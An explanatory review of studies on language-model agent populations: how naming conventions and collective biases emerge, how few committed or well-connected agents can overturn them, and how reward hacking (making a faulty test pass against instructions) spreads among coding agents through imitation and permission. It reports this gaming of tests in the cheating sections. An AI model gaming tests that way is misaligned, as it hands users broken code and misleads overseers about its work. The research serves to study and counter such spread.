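Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which random pairs of agents try to use the same word for something. In the classic version, each agent starts with an empty list of words. The speaker picks a word from its list at random, or invents one if it has none. If the listener knows the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its own list.

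Suppose four robots need a name for the place where lorries unload. The last four columns show each robot's list after the round.

| Round | Speaker → listener | Word | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | dock | dock | dock | – | – |
| 2 | C → D | bay | dock | dock | bay | bay |
| 3 | B → C | dock | dock | dock | bay, dock | bay |
| 4 | C → A | dock | dock | dock | dock | bay |
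| 5 | D → B | bay | dock | dock, bay | dock | bay |
| 6 | A → D | dock | dock | dock, bay | dock | bay, dock |
| 7 | D → B | dock | dock | dock | dock | dock |

All four robots now say "dock", although each dealt with only one other at a time. The result depended on luck, because D could just as easily have said "bay" in round 7. B and D would then have kept only "bay", and the group would have been evenly split again.

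Language models don't always follow these rules. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), listeners sometimes rejected a word they knew or replaced their whole list with an unfamiliar word.

### A bias that no single agent had

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) set no rule for how the models should use their experience. Two agents each named a letter at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included each agent's last five games but not the fact that the agent belonged to a group.

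Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters always settled on one. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents took at most about 15 rounds of 24 pairings, and Llama 2 agents took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

Luck alone did not decide which letter won. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

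The bias arose from how the agents used their history. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched to their partner's after a mismatch. If they had looked only at their last game, no convention could have formed, because an agent playing Q and an agent playing M would have swapped letters, leaving the group with as many of each as before.

By the third game, however, agents had two results to weigh, and they favored M. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. Agents that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Overall, agents chose M in 56.3% of third games. Each extra M made M more likely to match in later games, so the small preference grew.

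Llama 3 groups also chose M every time, and Llama 2 groups chose it in 36 of 40 runs. Claude groups chose it in 26 of 40, which could be due to chance.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) later ran simulations using pairs of words about people, reported in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. A few lucky matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but they average out in a large one and the bias prevails. Testing a single agent or a small group may therefore not reveal what a large group will do.

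### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to change an established convention. They started with groups that all used one letter, then introduced committed agents that always used the other. The table shows the smallest share of committed agents that converted everyone else.

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12.5% | 2% |
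| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 67% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned convention Q even without any agents committed to an alternative. In Llama 2 groups, committed agents had to be in the majority to overturn convention M. Llama 3 agents played in groups of 48 with a shorter memory, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others. In an experiment with people, the threshold for overturning a convention was a committed group of 25%.

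The committed agents' position in the network matters too. Franks (2013), in *Supporting cooperation and coordination in open multi-agent systems*, showed that small groups of "influencer agents" could steer which convention a population of simpler agents adopted, and looked for the network positions where they would have the most effect. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that could interact only with their neighbours, using choice probabilities taken from four language models. In the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents were those with the most neighbours, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were those with the fewest.

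In the bargaining networks described earlier, the most central agent could be weak because its neighbours had better alternatives. When agents are settling on a convention, having many neighbours is an advantage because agents want to match whoever they meet. An attacker could therefore change a convention with relatively few well-connected agents.

### Emergence or recall

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged from interaction within the group. When they showed models the rules of the game, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would converge. The models may therefore have been reproducing what their training data contained about such games.

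In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that every model they questioned answered as if it were playing against a single partner. The strategy in those answers, sticking to the first successful letter, would have made it harder for a group to agree, because different pairs start with different letters. Recall of training data also doesn't explain why a few committed agents can overturn a convention, or why different models favour different words.

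Both sides may be partly right. Models could have learned from their training data to repeat what works, but that rule doesn't specify a letter. The choice between Q and M came from the histories the agents built up as they played.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a more harmful kind of copying. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input.

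The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents and six models, though about four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Results varied among other models. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the increase was smaller, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

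Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Vaid did not choose which agents had cheating neighbours, apart from placing the planted cheat, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that varied the record. Cheating did not spread on the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

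### What rejecting the cheat changed

Rejection reduced copying but did not stop it. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

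Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked "accepted". Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before any code is accepted, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. It is still unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them spreading.

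Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, but mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### Agreeing without negotiating

Similar agents can also make compatible choices without copying one another. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), simulated robots each had to reach a different goal on a grid. They exchanged their rankings of the goals once. If two wanted the same goal, each asked its own copy of a language model which robot should have it. Making compatible choices without discussing them is called tacit coordination.

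In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. The team finishes in 8 steps if robot 1 takes G, because robot 2 then has to reach H, but in 5 if robot 2 takes G. Both robots therefore do best by naming robot 2 to take G. In the game's scoring, the result counts as 10 steps if each names itself and 11 if each names the other.

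Across 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time. Gemma 4 12B agreed most often (99.0%) and Llama 3.1 8B least often (60.6%). With every model, teams finished an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner than when the lowest-numbered robot always got the goal. The number of failed runs fell from 37 to 9.

The rule of choosing the lowest-numbered robot is easy to beat because it ignores distance. The prompt also gave the models the payoffs, so an ordinary program that chose the best agreement would have made the same choice as its copies every time, except perhaps in a tie. The study did not test such a program.

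### Copying, permission or shared training

Agents could end up behaving alike for three reasons. An agent may imitate what it sees others do, or infer from their behavior what the rules permit. Agents may also make the same choices without ever having influenced one another, because they had the same training.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes ways to tell whether agents share a norm or have each made the same choice independently. One is to stop the agents from affecting one another and see whether the pattern disappears. Another is to rerun the system and see whether it can settle on a different pattern. The Llama 3.1 groups' preference for M arose through interaction, but every run ended the same way, so by the second test it doesn't count as a norm.

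Vaid's experiments come close to the first test. In teams of 7 and 256 with empty records, only 2 of 314 agents cheated, so shared training alone did not produce the cheating. But when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, many agents cheated without having seen a cheat they could imitate, which suggests that they were responding to permission.

The next table combines results from three of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. "Rule" refers to the sentence about acceptance.

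| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, no rule | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No cheat, rule | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat, no rule or label | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Cheat marked "accepted", no rule | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Cheat without a label, rule | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat marked "accepted", rule | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The cheat and the rule each had a large effect on its own, so imitation and permission both seem to matter. The permission came from the system that graded the work rather than from a teammate, so its effect resembles deference to authority.

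Agents may have been imitating the method rather than the teammate. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as each agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still used it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

Cheating can also spread between very different models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, until it learned to tamper with its tests, then showed its code to other models. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. The rate was only 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 0.6% for a copy of Qwen without that training. Similarity to the source model was neither necessary nor sufficient for the cheat to spread, although weaker models may have been unable to carry it out.

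Shared training has more effect when agents can't see one another's choices. People in that position often rely on a focal point, an option that stands out. When asked to pick the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger, many choose 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that models from the same family match each other more often because their answers vary less, and that more reasoning did not help.

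If shared training is the cause, it should help agents that need to choose the same action and hinder those that need to choose different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of game with pairs of copies of the same model that could not communicate. Most models did well when both copies gained by choosing the same action. When the copies had to choose different actions, several small open models came close to the worst possible result, though two larger commercial models did much better. If two copies of one of those small models met in a narrow warehouse aisle, they might both reverse or both drive forward.

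None of these experiments shows how conventions would form among agents from different companies. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest running the naming game with mixed groups of models, which would make the agents much less alike while still letting them learn from one another.
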